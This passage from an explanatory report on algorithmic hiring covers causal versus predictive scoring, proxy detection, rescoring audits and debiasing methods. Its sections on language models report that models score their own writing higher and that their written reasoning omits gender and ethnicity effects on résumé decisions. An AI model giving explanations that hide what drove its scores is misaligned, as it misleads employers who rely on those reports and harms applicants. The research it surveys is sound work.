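*General agents contain world models*, a 2025 follow-up, similarly argues that any goal-directed system that is sufficiently capable and general must have learned a model of how its environment works. A résumé scorer with one narrow task is not general, but some employers now score résumés with systems built for a wide range of tasks.

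### What a language model can know about a job

Large language models are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. An employer can give one a résumé and a job description and ask for a score, without supplying any past hiring decisions. The training text includes manuals, job advertisements and reports of experiments, so the model can draw on causal knowledge that no employer's records contain. If someone asks whether lacrosse makes people better programmers, the model can base its answer on what people have written about programming. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the causal information comes from the people who wrote the training text.

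A model's ability to reason about causes when asked does not show that this reasoning produces its score for a résumé.

Recent tests of causal reasoning often follow Pearl's three levels. *METER* (2026) contains 4,145 items, each with a passage and questions at all three levels. Using the same passage for every level makes it easier to tell a failure of causal reasoning from a failure to understand the subject. In a medical example, the model has to infer that a procedure to clear a blocked artery will restore blood flow. *InterveneBench* (2026) tests reasoning about interventions in real social systems, which is closer to an employer's problem.

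The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current language models have limited ability to reason about causes in a given context. It also finds that researchers have mostly studied whether models understand causal statements in text, and have paid less attention to interventions and counterfactuals. There is therefore less evidence on the questions that matter most in hiring, such as whether a candidate would perform better after training.

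*Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that counterfactual questions are hard for these models because their training data record what happened, and nobody can observe what would have happened instead. This argument seems too strong if it implies that models can't learn to answer such questions, since people also write down experiments, explanations and worked counterfactuals. But even a perfect reasoner could not tell from the lacrosse table alone whether managers favoured men or whether lacrosse taught teamwork. At best, it could ask how the managers made their decisions.

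### Résumés in the model's own words

Changing one part of an application and leaving the rest alone can show what moves a model's score. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested the effect of wording this way in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common and had several models rewrite the summary at the top. They then had a model compare two summaries of the same candidate, one written by a person and one by the model itself, and pick the stronger.

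Xu and colleagues measured the bias as the share of pairs in which the model picked its own text minus the share in which it picked the other text. After they adjusted for length, tone and other measurable qualities, the bias was between 67% and 82% for the five larger models. GPT-4o had the highest bias, which means it would choose its own text about 91% of the time when the texts were otherwise comparable. Smaller models had much weaker preferences, and the smallest had none.

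To check whether the models simply write better summaries, Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs without knowing who had written what. The three models in this comparison consistently preferred their own summaries even where the human judges preferred the human-written one. Results were less clear when both summaries came from models. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's text to its own, and no model had a statistically significant preference for its own text once the researchers used human judgements as the standard.

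In a simulation covering 24 occupations, Xu and colleagues entered five candidates twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by a model, and had that model choose four finalists from the ten entries. The entries with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The wording caused the difference, because both entries for a candidate described the same person. But a model that picks its own text 91% of the time when only the wording differs might still prefer a better candidate with a human-written summary.

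*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and compared the effect of wording with that of qualifications. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. When the models saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most popular writer, scored 0.45 points above the average letter for the same candidate. When they also saw the CV, the best writers' advantage fell to 0.12 points. The models' preference for their own letters ranged from almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the models saw only the CV, the scores of stronger and weaker candidates differed by an average of 2.25 points.

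Small differences still matter near a cut-off. In the worst combination, 25 stronger candidates used a small model that runs on a laptop and 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the stronger candidates lost their place in the top half because of the model they used, and about two more would have lost it anyway. Pagan and colleagues did not include letters written by people, so their results don't show whether the large preference for machine-written text persists in newer models. Their candidates also had not applied for the jobs.

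The two studies suggest different mechanisms. Xu and colleagues think that models may recognize their own writing. Telling the model not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the text lowered GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61%, and LLaMA 3.3's from 79% to 30%. But the instruction also told the model to focus on the quality of the content, so the drop isn't clear evidence of recognition. Pagan and colleagues found that measurable features of the text accounted for nearly all the differences between writers. When evaluators saw only the letter, they rewarded similarity to the job advertisement most. GPT-4o-mini's letters were the most similar. They came second when judged alone, but slightly below average when the CV was also available.

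A letter's similarity to the job advertisement seems to be a shortcut for judging whether an applicant has relevant experience. Someone whose letter matches closely may well have that experience, but a language model can write a matching letter for anyone.

Xu and colleagues also took a majority vote among a large model and two small ones with little self-preference, which cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 30%. Part of this reduction doesn't require better judgement. If the two small models chose at random, they would outvote the large model a quarter of the time, which would halve its bias but also halve its advantage in picking out better summaries.

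### Stated reasons and actual causes

Unlike a weighted sum, a language model can produce an explanation of its score, but the explanation is useful to an employer only if it identifies what influenced the score. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. In its example, a model compares two candidates for a nursing job: a compassionate, highly intelligent man of 54 and a woman of 26 who enjoys helping people and solves problems well. The model gives the woman a 74% chance of being more qualified. If her sex affected that figure and the explanation mentions only her problem-solving, the explanation is incomplete. If her problem-solving had no effect, the explanation is also unsound.

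*Thought Branches* (2025), which analyses how the model Qwen3-8B assesses résumés for an IT job, notes that researchers have repeatedly found effects of ethnicity and gender on models' résumé decisions, but that the models' written reasoning virtually never mentions them. An employer who checked the reasoning for discrimination would therefore miss these effects.

The reasons a model gives for rejecting a candidate sometimes affect its choice. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this with quiz questions, where the "candidates" were possible answers with short profiles. A model chose one and explained what a rejected option lacked. Rastogi then added the missing fact to that option's profile and asked again. In one case, a model rejected a 1921 film because its profile didn't mention the director's death, then switched to that film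 when Rastogi added a sentence about the death.

In a run with three small open models, adding the fact a model had listed as missing changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length (odds ratio 3.57). Rastogi found no clear effect when he repeated this comparison with three other models, or with six options instead of four. With six options, even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when he added it to the rejected option than to one the model had not mentioned. In about 32% of specific complaints, the profile already contained what the model listed as missing. Larger models assessing real applicants may behave differently, but the same test would be easy to run on them. If a model rejects someone for lacking SQL, the employer can add a line about SQL and see whether the score changes.

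*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers more favourable evidence. It tests whether a model's explanation helps a second model predict how the first will answer a related question, and finds that it did for every model evaluated. The paper also concludes that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks, so their explanations are more than plausible stories.

An explanation can help an observer predict decisions and still omit important causes. If a model followed the old managers' rule and always cited skill as the reason for its scores, its explanations would help an observer predict many of those scores but would always leave out the penalty for women.

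Checking a model's explanations against the résumé also can't reveal every feature that affected the score. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes an audit of four open-weight models with 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. Its baseline résumés contain exactly the qualifications each job requires, so failing to shortlist one contradicts the job description. A model could pass such an audit, and its explanations could describe every résumé correctly, even if a feature missing from those explanations affected its scores. To detect that, the employer has to change the suspected feature and score the résumé again, as Collier did at St George's when he had the same applicant entered twice.

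## When a correlation is enough

An employer could accept that its records don't reveal causes but argue that it doesn't need to know them, because it is trying to predict which applicants will do well, not change how well they do. If lacrosse players did perform better at the job, hiring them would give the employer better employees whether the sport had taught them teamwork or had attracted people who already had it.

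### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, make this argument by comparing two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work only needs to know how likely rain is.

Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff. A change in the decision then affects the payoff in two ways:

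dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the decision's value with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella is worth a lot in rain and nothing in sunshine, so calculating this term requires predicting Y. The second term is the decision's effect on the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters, and calculating it requires causal knowledge. This term is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. A rain dance is worth nothing apart from any rain it brings, so its first term is zero.

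In hiring, let Y be how well an applicant would do the job if hired. Offering the job doesn't change Y, so choosing among applicants is an umbrella problem. Kleinberg and colleagues list a similar example, predicting which teachers will add the most value.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement, which does little for patients who die before they have recovered. They used 3,305 variables from US insurance claims to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. About 4% of patients died in that period, but over 40% of the 1% with the highest predicted risk did. A doctor could use this forecast without knowing why any of the variables mattered. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them, which would have made part of the problem causal.

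A feature that doesn't affect performance can be just as useful in hiring. Suppose that in the running example 60% of skilled applicants and 20% of unskilled ones subscribe to a trade magazine, regardless of sex. Reading it teaches them nothing, but skilled people find it more interesting. Of the 400 subscribers, 300 are skilled. An employer that hired 300 subscribers at random would get 225 skilled people on average, compared with 150 if it chose from all the applicants.

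Some evidence suggests that forecasts of this kind are beneficial in other fields. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, but not hiring. They describe every one as a "free lunch". They conclude that such tools deserve much more research and careful evaluation, not that governments should necessarily expand the ones they studied.

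### Questions weighted by correlation alone

Psychologists applied the forecasting idea long before machine learning. With a method called the weighted application blank, a firm compares how its better and worse employees answered each question on the application form. If 60% of the better employees had stayed in their last job for more than two years, compared with 35% of the worse ones, a new applicant who had also done so might get 25 points. An answer equally common in both groups earns no points, however relevant it looks. The applicant's score is the sum of the points.

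Critics called this approach "dustbowl empiricism" because it collected correlations without any theory of the job. Part of their objection was statistical. If a firm tries 100 questions that have nothing to do with performance, about five will pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. The remedy is to check the weights on employees whose answers were not used to set them.

Machine learning builds a similar check into the fitting. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a model with two features. Least squares estimates their weights as 1 ± 0.001 and 4 ± 10. The second estimate is mostly noise, so shrinking it towards zero could improve the predictions. The software sets the amount of shrinkage by testing different amounts on records held back from the fitting. Weights chosen this way are good for predicting, but Kleinberg and colleagues warn that they come with few guarantees about what each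 one means.

The other criticisms apply even to weights that pass the check. A firm that doesn't know why an answer predicts performance can't tell when the answer will stop predicting it, and can't give a rejected applicant a reason. The answers to some questions, such as whether the applicant owns a home, may also be correlated with race.

Kim contrasts data mining with traditional testing, in which employers generally started with a skill they thought relevant and then had professionals develop a measure of it. The weighted application blank is an early exception, because its users started with whatever was on the form. The complaint about unexplained correlations is therefore much older than the current technology.

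### A personality test at 1,363 stores

A large US retailer provided an unusually good test of whether better forecasts disadvantage minority applicants. Until June 1999 its store managers hired informally, using a short paper form and an interview. Over the next year all 1,363 stores switched to electronic kiosks, where applicants also took a 100-question personality test covering conscientiousness, agreeableness and extroversion. Managers received each applicant's colour-coded score and still made the decision, but the firm strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone in the lowest quarter, marked red. Fewer than 1% of later hires came from that group.

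Because stores got the kiosks in different months, Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, could compare hires at stores that already had the test with hires made at the same time at stores that did not. They also adjusted for lasting differences between stores. Their data covered 33,924 hires, of whom 8,363 had taken the test.

The test raised the average length of employment by about 22 days, or 12%, and the median by 8 or 9 days. The firm did not assign the kiosks at random, so stores might have received them when their turnover was unusually high and about to fall anyway. Autor and Scarborough looked for such a pattern in the months before each store's switch and found none. The firm adopted the test because its managers thought turnover was too high, so length of employment was one of the outcomes it wanted, not only a stand-in for performance.

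Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than white applicants on the test on average, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 lower. Even so, the test had no measurable effect on the racial make-up of hires, and the estimated changes in each group's share were all below half a percentage point and statistically insignificant. Autor and Scarborough had no count of applicants from before the switch, so they could have missed a change in hiring rates if the kiosks had changed who applied.

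They explain the result by comparing the test with the earlier interviews, which had already given managers some impression of each applicant. If those impressions were on average no more favourable to minority applicants than the test, the scores gave managers no reason to think less of the group. The scores gave them a better idea of which people within each group would stay. If the interviews had favoured minority applicants relative to the test, minority hiring would have fallen.

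Autor and Scarborough go further and conclude that neither the interviews nor the test was biased. They simulated six combinations of bias and group differences, and the only one that fitted the data assumed that both measures were unbiased and that white applicants would stay longer on average. This conclusion is less secure than the finding about hiring because it assumes that length of employment is a fair measure of productivity. They acknowledge that if this measure is racially biased, their results show only that the test was no more biased than the interviews. People also leave jobs because of how managers treat them, as the promotion data from another retail chain suggested.

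Applicants may still have been treated unequally even though the switch had no measurable effect. In the year after the switch, the stores hired 10.2% of white applicants and 7.2% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 71% of the rate for white applicants, below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule of thumb, though some of the gap may reflect which stores people applied to.

The retailer's gain is also not necessarily a gain for society. If the people it hired would have been just as productive at a competitor, the test mainly moved good workers from one firm to another.

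### A difference in scores between groups

The personality test correlates with race, so it is a proxy under the broadest definition. But that correlation can't be the whole reason the test worked. A feature that revealed only race wouldn't help a manager choose among Black applicants, because it would be the same for all of them. At the retailer, the test lengthened employment by about 23 days among both Black and white hires. The estimate for Hispanic hires was 13 days, which was not statistically distinguishable from the others.

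Lacrosse would fail this test, because it doesn't help to predict hiring among men alone or among women alone.

Autor and Scarborough also found that before any store used the test, hires stayed longer at stores whose later applicants had higher average scores, even after adjusting for each worker's race. They could not link individuals' scores to how long those individuals stayed, so this evidence is indirect.

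A score gap may therefore reflect a real difference in something the job needs, a flaw in the test that affects one group more, or both. The size of the gap alone isn't enough to tell which. A test with a much larger gap than this one could have reduced minority hiring, and Autor and Scarborough note that gaps on standard ability tests are larger.

### Forecasting the wrong outcome

A correlation can be enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella because the forecast is based on records of rain, which is what the person cares about. An employer cares about skill but may have only records of whom it hired. Playing lacrosse helps predict who was hired, even though it is unrelated to skill.

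In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that an algorithm could improve greatly on judges' bail decisions. They add that its users have to be clear about how predictions lead to decisions, include everything that matters in the payoff, and estimate without bias what would have happened under different decisions. That estimate is especially hard for an employer because of selective labels, meaning that it sees job performance only for the people it hired.

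### Applicants who imitate the signal

Applicants respond to what employers reward. Suppose word gets out that the employer favours subscribers to the trade magazine, and half of the 600 applicants who don't subscribe take out a subscription, regardless of skill. How well a subscription then predicts skill depends on why subscribers were more skilled in the first place.

| | Subscribers who are skilled | Skilled applicants in total |
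|---|---|---|
| Before | 75% | 500 |
| After, if skilled people merely like the magazine | 57% | 500 |
| After, if reading the magazine explains the whole difference | 75% | 625 |

The records from before the change are the same in both cases. In the middle row, applicants have gamed the predictor, so the signal is much less useful, but nobody has become better at the job. If all the remaining applicants subscribed too, the signal would be useless for predicting skill. In the last row, applicants have improved, and the employer has 125 more skilled people to choose from.

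In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) use causal models to distinguish gaming from improvement. They prove that any procedure for designing a predictor that encourages people to improve must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. Much of the earlier research tried to limit gaming by using a cost function to model how hard it is for people to change their features. Miller and colleagues show that choosing a suitable cost function can also require causal inference.

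An employer can slow down imitation by keeping its features secret, but then applicants get no guidance on how to improve. The employer can also prefer signals that are hard to fake. A subscription costs little, and matching a cover letter to the job advertisement now takes almost no effort. A personality test is harder to fake, but applicants can still guess which answers a shop would like. Autor and Scarborough's figures come from the year the test was introduced, before applicants had much time to learn about it, so they don't show how long the benefit lasted.

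### When conditions change

A correlation can also disappear without anyone trying to exploit it. *Big Data* (2016), a US Federal Trade Commission report for businesses, gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated the number of flu cases from Google searches. It seemed accurate at first but later became highly inaccurate. One possible reason is that people also search for flu when the local news reports an outbreak on the other side of the world.

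Many researchers expected predictors based on causes to cope better with such changes. If a predictor uses all the direct causes of an outcome, and those causes keep producing it in the same way, no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error when the features' values change arbitrarily.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt tested this expectation on 16 tasks, such as predicting whether someone is unemployed, has diabetes or will return to hospital. They trained models on some groups or settings and tested them on others. For each task, they made a strict list of features that almost certainly affect the outcome and a longer list that added features that arguably do. For diabetes, the strict list included education and past smoking. Obesity was only on the longer list because it raises the risk of diabetes, but diabetes treatment can also cause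 weight gain. High blood pressure was on neither list because it is more plausibly an effect of diabetes than a cause.

In every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate than models restricted to causes, both in the original setting and in the new one. Their accuracy also fell no more in the new setting than that of the restricted models. Adding effects of the outcome to the list of causes improved accuracy in new settings, and methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary ones.

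For two of the hospital tasks, the strict lists had only 5 of the 7,491 features, so some of their disadvantage may come from a lack of information. But the longer list for those tasks had 1,445 features and did no better than the full set.

Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory, which guarantees protection against the worst case. In their simulations, causal features did better only when conditions changed a lot, and the real changes in the 16 tasks were apparently milder. None of the tasks was hiring, and all of them used existing records, so they don't test what happens when applicants adapt to a score.

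Later work has tried to explain the finding rather than overturn it. In *When Shifts Happen*, Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues attribute it to hidden confounders that are distributed differently in each setting. Suppose good schooling improves job performance and makes people more likely to use a certain program. Also suppose schooling varies between regions but isn't in the records. Using the program doesn't make anyone better at the job, but it is evidence of good schooling, so it helps the predictor in a new region. In one of their experiments, a standard model was 69.9% accurate in new settings with only causal features and 77.0% accurate with all features.

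This explanation is less comforting for hiring than for medicine. Once a vendor deletes sex from the records, sex becomes a hidden confounder, and playing lacrosse improves the predictions because it indicates the applicant's sex. If a non-causal feature is still accurate at a new firm, the reason may be that managers there have the same prejudice.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, agree that ordinary prediction often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. They say this is because researchers often can't tell from the available data which features have a stable relationship with the outcome, and because the stable features may predict it only weakly.

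Kostin and colleagues then ask whether causal knowledge helps someone who has plenty of old records and a few labels from the new setting, such as an employer that has opened its first office abroad and seen how its first few hires there performed. Causal knowledge can narrow the choice to a few sets of features that might be stable. For linear models, they prove that a small number of new labels is enough to pick the best set if the sets differ sufficiently in accuracy, and that no method can pick it reliably if they differ too little. Halving the difference roughly doubles the number of labels needed. Causal knowledge helps most when conditions change a lot, because big changes make the differences in accuracy larger.

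### Commuting distance

A forecast that is accurate, stable and hard to imitate can still rely on a legally protected characteristic. The FTC points out that a US lender can't refuse loans to single people even if its data show that they are less likely to repay. By itself, the umbrella argument would allow an employer to use sex or race directly whenever that improved the forecast.

The distance between an applicant's home and the workplace is a harder case. Evolv, a company that analysed workforce data for employers, found that distance strongly predicted how long employees stayed. According to Kim, Evolv left distance out of its hiring algorithm because housing patterns are correlated with race. In the FTC's account, one unnamed company found the correlation and another decided for the same reason not to use it.

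Unlike lacrosse, distance probably has a causal effect, because a long commute makes a job harder to keep. If so, it would predict quitting even among people of the same race, so it would not be a proxy for race under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. In a segregated city, using it could still lower one racial group's scores much more than another's. An employer therefore can't decide whether to use a feature only by checking whether it is a cause, and a feature that is merely correlated with the outcome can still be useful.

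Kim suggests that an employer could use the same finding differently, by offering flexible hours or public transport passes to people who live far away. Passes would help if long journeys make people quit, but not if people who live far away tend to take the job only until they find something closer to home. The correlation with distance is enough to predict who will leave, but an employer that wants them to stay has to find out why they leave.

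## Finding and removing group information

An employer that has decided to keep sex and race out of its predictor must find the features that reveal them, then stop the predictor from using that information. Many statistical methods for this rely on correlations alone, so they don't need a diagram of what causes what.

### Guessing the characteristic from the features

A simple check is to train a second predictor to predict applicants' sex or race from their features. If it is more accurate than chance on applicants left out of its training data, the features contain group information. In the running example, the best rule classifies every lacrosse player as a man and everyone else as a woman, which is right for 650 of the 1,000 applicants. With five features that each predict sex as well as lacrosse does and are unrelated to one another within each sex, the best rule would be right for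 79% of applicants, and with twenty such features it would be right for 95%.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, applied this check to 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They trained models to predict each person's occupation from the text, which recruiting software may need to do when it searches for candidates. They then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". To measure how much gender information was left, they took a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation and trained models to guess gender from the remaining text. A model that used only which words appeared was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%.

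The occupation models also still treated men and women differently after names and pronouns were deleted. Before the deletions, the word-based model recognized 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those the model recognized. Across occupations, the model's advantage for women correlated at 0.85 with their share of the occupation. The deletions lowered this correlation to 0.74 and narrowed the gaps, with almost no change in overall accuracy. The neural network gave more weight to the word "women" once the pronouns were gone, so it seems to have recovered some of the deleted information from other words.

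The labels were people's stated occupations, so prejudiced managers did not produce these gaps. Gender helped the models predict those labels because most surgeons are men and most nurses are women.

If a model can guess an applicant's group from the features, those features could reveal the group to a hiring predictor, but the predictor may not use that information. A failed guess doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a better model might still find it.

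### Deleting revealing features

The obvious remedy for features that reveal sex is to delete them. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) tested how well this works in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, starting with 709,000 résumés sent to eight US technology firms. Because men and women often apply for different kinds of job, the researchers paired men's résumés with women's that had the same level of degree, the same field of study, and similar skills and experience, which left 348,000 résumés. They then removed more and more text and measured how well a model could still tell the men's résumés from the women's.

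The measure is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen pair of résumés, one from a man and one from a woman, in the right order. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Removed from the résumés | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words, such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
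| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a neural network | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 20,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 0.64 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 0.54 |

Removing hobbies made almost no difference, so an employer would have achieved little by deleting only words like "lacrosse". Switching to BigBird, which can also pick up context and writing style, recovered more information than removing gendered words and hobbies had hidden.

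Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. They could lower the gender score to about 0.7 without making this screening model less accurate. Further deletions reduced its accuracy, and removing enough text to hide gender altogether made it useless, because some of the most revealing words, such as "forklift", "mechanical" and "administrative", describe kinds of work. Others, such as "Wellesley" and "ballet", may have little to do with a technical job.

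The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers didn't retrain BigBird after the later deletions. A model trained on the shortened résumés might have predicted gender from other clues. The screening model might also have lost less accuracy if they had retrained it. The researchers measured its accuracy as agreement with the firms' recruiters, so if the recruiters favoured men, accuracy may have fallen partly because the model became less biased.

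Deleting everything correlated with race or gender is also impractical, as the law review article *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* and De-Arteaga and colleagues both conclude.

### Searching for combinations that affect the score

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, look for parts of a predictor that both reveal the characteristic and affect the score. Their method applies to weighted sums. If the score is w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ, a component is

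P = a₁w₁x₁ + a₂w₂x₂ + … + aₖwₖxₖ

where each a is between 0 and 1. A component can therefore include all of one term, none of another and a fraction of a third. They calculate two numbers for each component:

association = (correlation between P and the characteristic)²

influence = variance of P / variance of the score

A component counts as a proxy if its association and influence both reach limits the auditor chose. The search looks for the component with the most influence among those with enough association. The exact version finds a proxy whenever one exists, but it can be hard to compute. An approximate version took less than a second in the researchers' tests. It always flags a predictor that contains a proxy, but it can also flag one that doesn't, because it overestimates influence.

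After the vendor deletes sex, the earlier predictor of "hired" uses skill and lacrosse, with weights of 0.4 and 0.08. The lacrosse term has an association of 0.12 with sex and an influence of 0.03. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting the limit for either measure much above 0.05. With both limits at 0.05, the lacrosse term alone has too little influence to count as a proxy. But adding 15% of the skill term to it gives a component with an association of 0.07 and an influence just over 0.05, which the search identifies as a proxy.

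A feature's influence on scores can be a poor guide to its effect on recommendations. Lacrosse accounts for only 3% of the variance in these scores, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it determines which skilled applicants the employer recommends.

The search is most useful when many features each reveal a little about group membership. Yeom and colleagues trained a predictor of violent crime rates on 90 facts about 1,994 US communities, after removing direct measures of race. The single feature most closely related to the communities' racial make-up had an association of 0.73 with it. A combination of 58 features had an association of 0.85, and its influence on the predictions was 0.34. An auditor who checked features one at a time would have missed this stronger association.

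An auditor can also exempt one feature whose use seems justified. The search then ignores a proxy if removing the exempt feature would stop it from being a proxy, and if it isn't much more closely associated with the characteristic than that feature is. In a model imitating the Chicago police's scores for the risk of involvement in a shooting, exempting gang membership removed the strongest proxies for race. Exemption did not help with the crime predictor, because so many other features carried the same information. Someone still has to decide whether an exemption is justified, because the statistics don't show that.

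### Changing a feature and rescoring

An auditor who can't see a predictor's weights can still change an application and score it again, as Collier did at St George's. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, turns this into a routine check of every decision. The auditor lists the protected characteristics and suspected proxies, sets them all to the values typical of the favoured group, and runs the same scoring system again. The shift is

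shift = original score − new score

and the audit flags any decision where the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

In the running example, an auditor would find the problem only if they suspected lacrosse. They would then change every applicant's lacrosse entry to "plays". The scores of the 375 skilled applicants who don't play would rise from 0.48 to 0.56, so the audit would flag all of their rejections. Reversing those decisions would give the employer all 500 skilled applicants and nobody else.

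Barach tested the method on public data sets rather than real hiring decisions. One of them, Adult, contains US census records. Barach trained a model to predict which people earn more than $50,000 and treated a prediction of high income as an acceptance. The inputs included sex, race and whether the person was over 40, so this mainly tested whether the method could find direct use of protected characteristics, rather than use of proxies. The model accepted 12.8% of people, and women's acceptance rate was 7.8% of men's.

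The audit flagged 8.0% of the decisions. Reversing them all raised the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates to 0.449, still far below four fifths. Barach explains that features classed as merit, such as education and working hours, also carry information about sex.

Reversing the flagged decisions would improve the ratio but reduce the total number of acceptances. It would change 7.1% of all decisions from acceptances to rejections and only 0.9% from rejections to acceptances. These figures imply that women's acceptance rate would rise from about 1.4% to 3.6%, while men's would fall from about 18% to 8%. Barach recommends sending flagged decisions to a person instead of reversing them automatically.

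According to Barach, the size of the shift in score after rescoring identifies flagged decisions much better than group membership does. This is almost guaranteed, because the same rescoring determines which decisions the audit flags. An earlier design, which ranked decisions by how much of their score came from suspect features, did worse than chance. It ignored how close each score was to the cut-off, and a large penalty doesn't change the outcome for someone who would have been rejected anyway.

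Rescoring measures only the effect of the entries the auditor changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the pronouns and other gendered words in the biographies they studied, and 4.6% to 12.2% of the predicted occupations changed, depending on the model. They warn that this doesn't show what the model would have predicted if the person had been of the other gender, because much else in the biography might also have been different.

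### Fitting with the characteristic, then averaging it out

If a vendor deletes sex before fitting the predictor, other features can take over its weight. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose fitting the predictor with sex included, so that sex accounts for its own share of the correlation, and then giving every applicant the average value of sex when calculating scores.

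With skill, lacrosse and sex as features, least squares gives

score = 0.2 + 0.4 (if skilled) + 0 (if the applicant plays lacrosse) − 0.2 (if a woman)

Half of the applicants are women, so everyone gets half of the penalty:

score = 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 (if skilled) = 0.1 + 0.4 (if skilled)

The model gives lacrosse no weight and ranks all skilled applicants ahead of all unskilled ones. The vendor needs to know the sex of the people in the training records, but not of new applicants.

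In this example, deleting both sex and lacrosse would have given the same score as averaging out sex, because skill is equally common among men and women. Averaging works better when a job-relevant feature differs between groups. Suppose that 60% of the men and 40% of the women are skilled, with everything else unchanged. If the vendor deletes only sex, skill gets a weight of 0.435 and lacrosse a weight of 0.077. If it deletes both, skill gets a weight of 0.44, because being skilled is now a weak sign of being a man. Fitting the model with sex included and then averaging it out still gives skill a weight of exactly 0.4 and lacrosse a weight of zero.

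Pope and Sydnor illustrate their method with data from a US system for profiling unemployed workers. They report that the method can remove proxy effects while predicting more accurately than a model that excludes all contentious features.

The method is not meant to equalize results. In the changed population, men average 0.34 and women 0.26, because more of the men are skilled. An employer that needs equal selection rates would have to take an additional step.

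This method works perfectly here because the managers subtracted the same 0.2 from every woman's score. If they had given women less credit for skill, the vendor would need separate formulas for men and women. *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2024) describes a more general version that handles this case. It calculates the score an applicant would get as a member of each group, then gives everyone with the same features the same weighted mixture of those scores. Zhu calls this "mistaken identity" because the employer has to act as if every applicant belonged to the same blended group.

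Employers may hesitate to use sex or race even for this purpose. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, another law review article, warns that hiding these characteristics from a model makes bias harder to detect, but it adds that scholars have begun to question whether methods that take race into account are lawful. Prince and Schwarcz want the law to encourage such methods. Their possible remedies include requiring firms to collect data on protected characteristics and to use models that isolate the predictive power of other features.

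### Training against an adversary

Neural networks have no separate weight on sex that a vendor could average out. One alternative is adversarial training, which trains two models together. The predictor tries to match the labels, while a second model, the adversary, tries to guess each applicant's sex from the predictor's score or from its internal calculations. The training procedure adjusts the predictor to make

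prediction error − λ × adversary's error

as small as possible. The vendor chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up in order to confuse the adversary. If λ is zero, the predictor ignores the adversary.

In the running example, only lacrosse players score 0.56 or 0.16, so an adversary can infer from either score that the applicant is probably a man. Ignoring lacrosse prevents this and raises the predictor's total squared error only from 168.8 to 170. But if 60% of men and 40% of women are skilled, scores that reflect skill also help the adversary predict gender. A large λ then makes the predictor use skill less, even though the employer wants to find skilled applicants.

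A vendor also can't be sure that group information is gone just because its adversary failed to detect it. Another model, trained afterwards on the same scores, might succeed.

### Language models in realistic hiring prompts

A language model has learned about names, colleges and hobbies before an employer uses it. The employer can tell it to ignore race and sex. This seemed to work in simple tests, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that it often failed when the instructions looked more like a real employer's.

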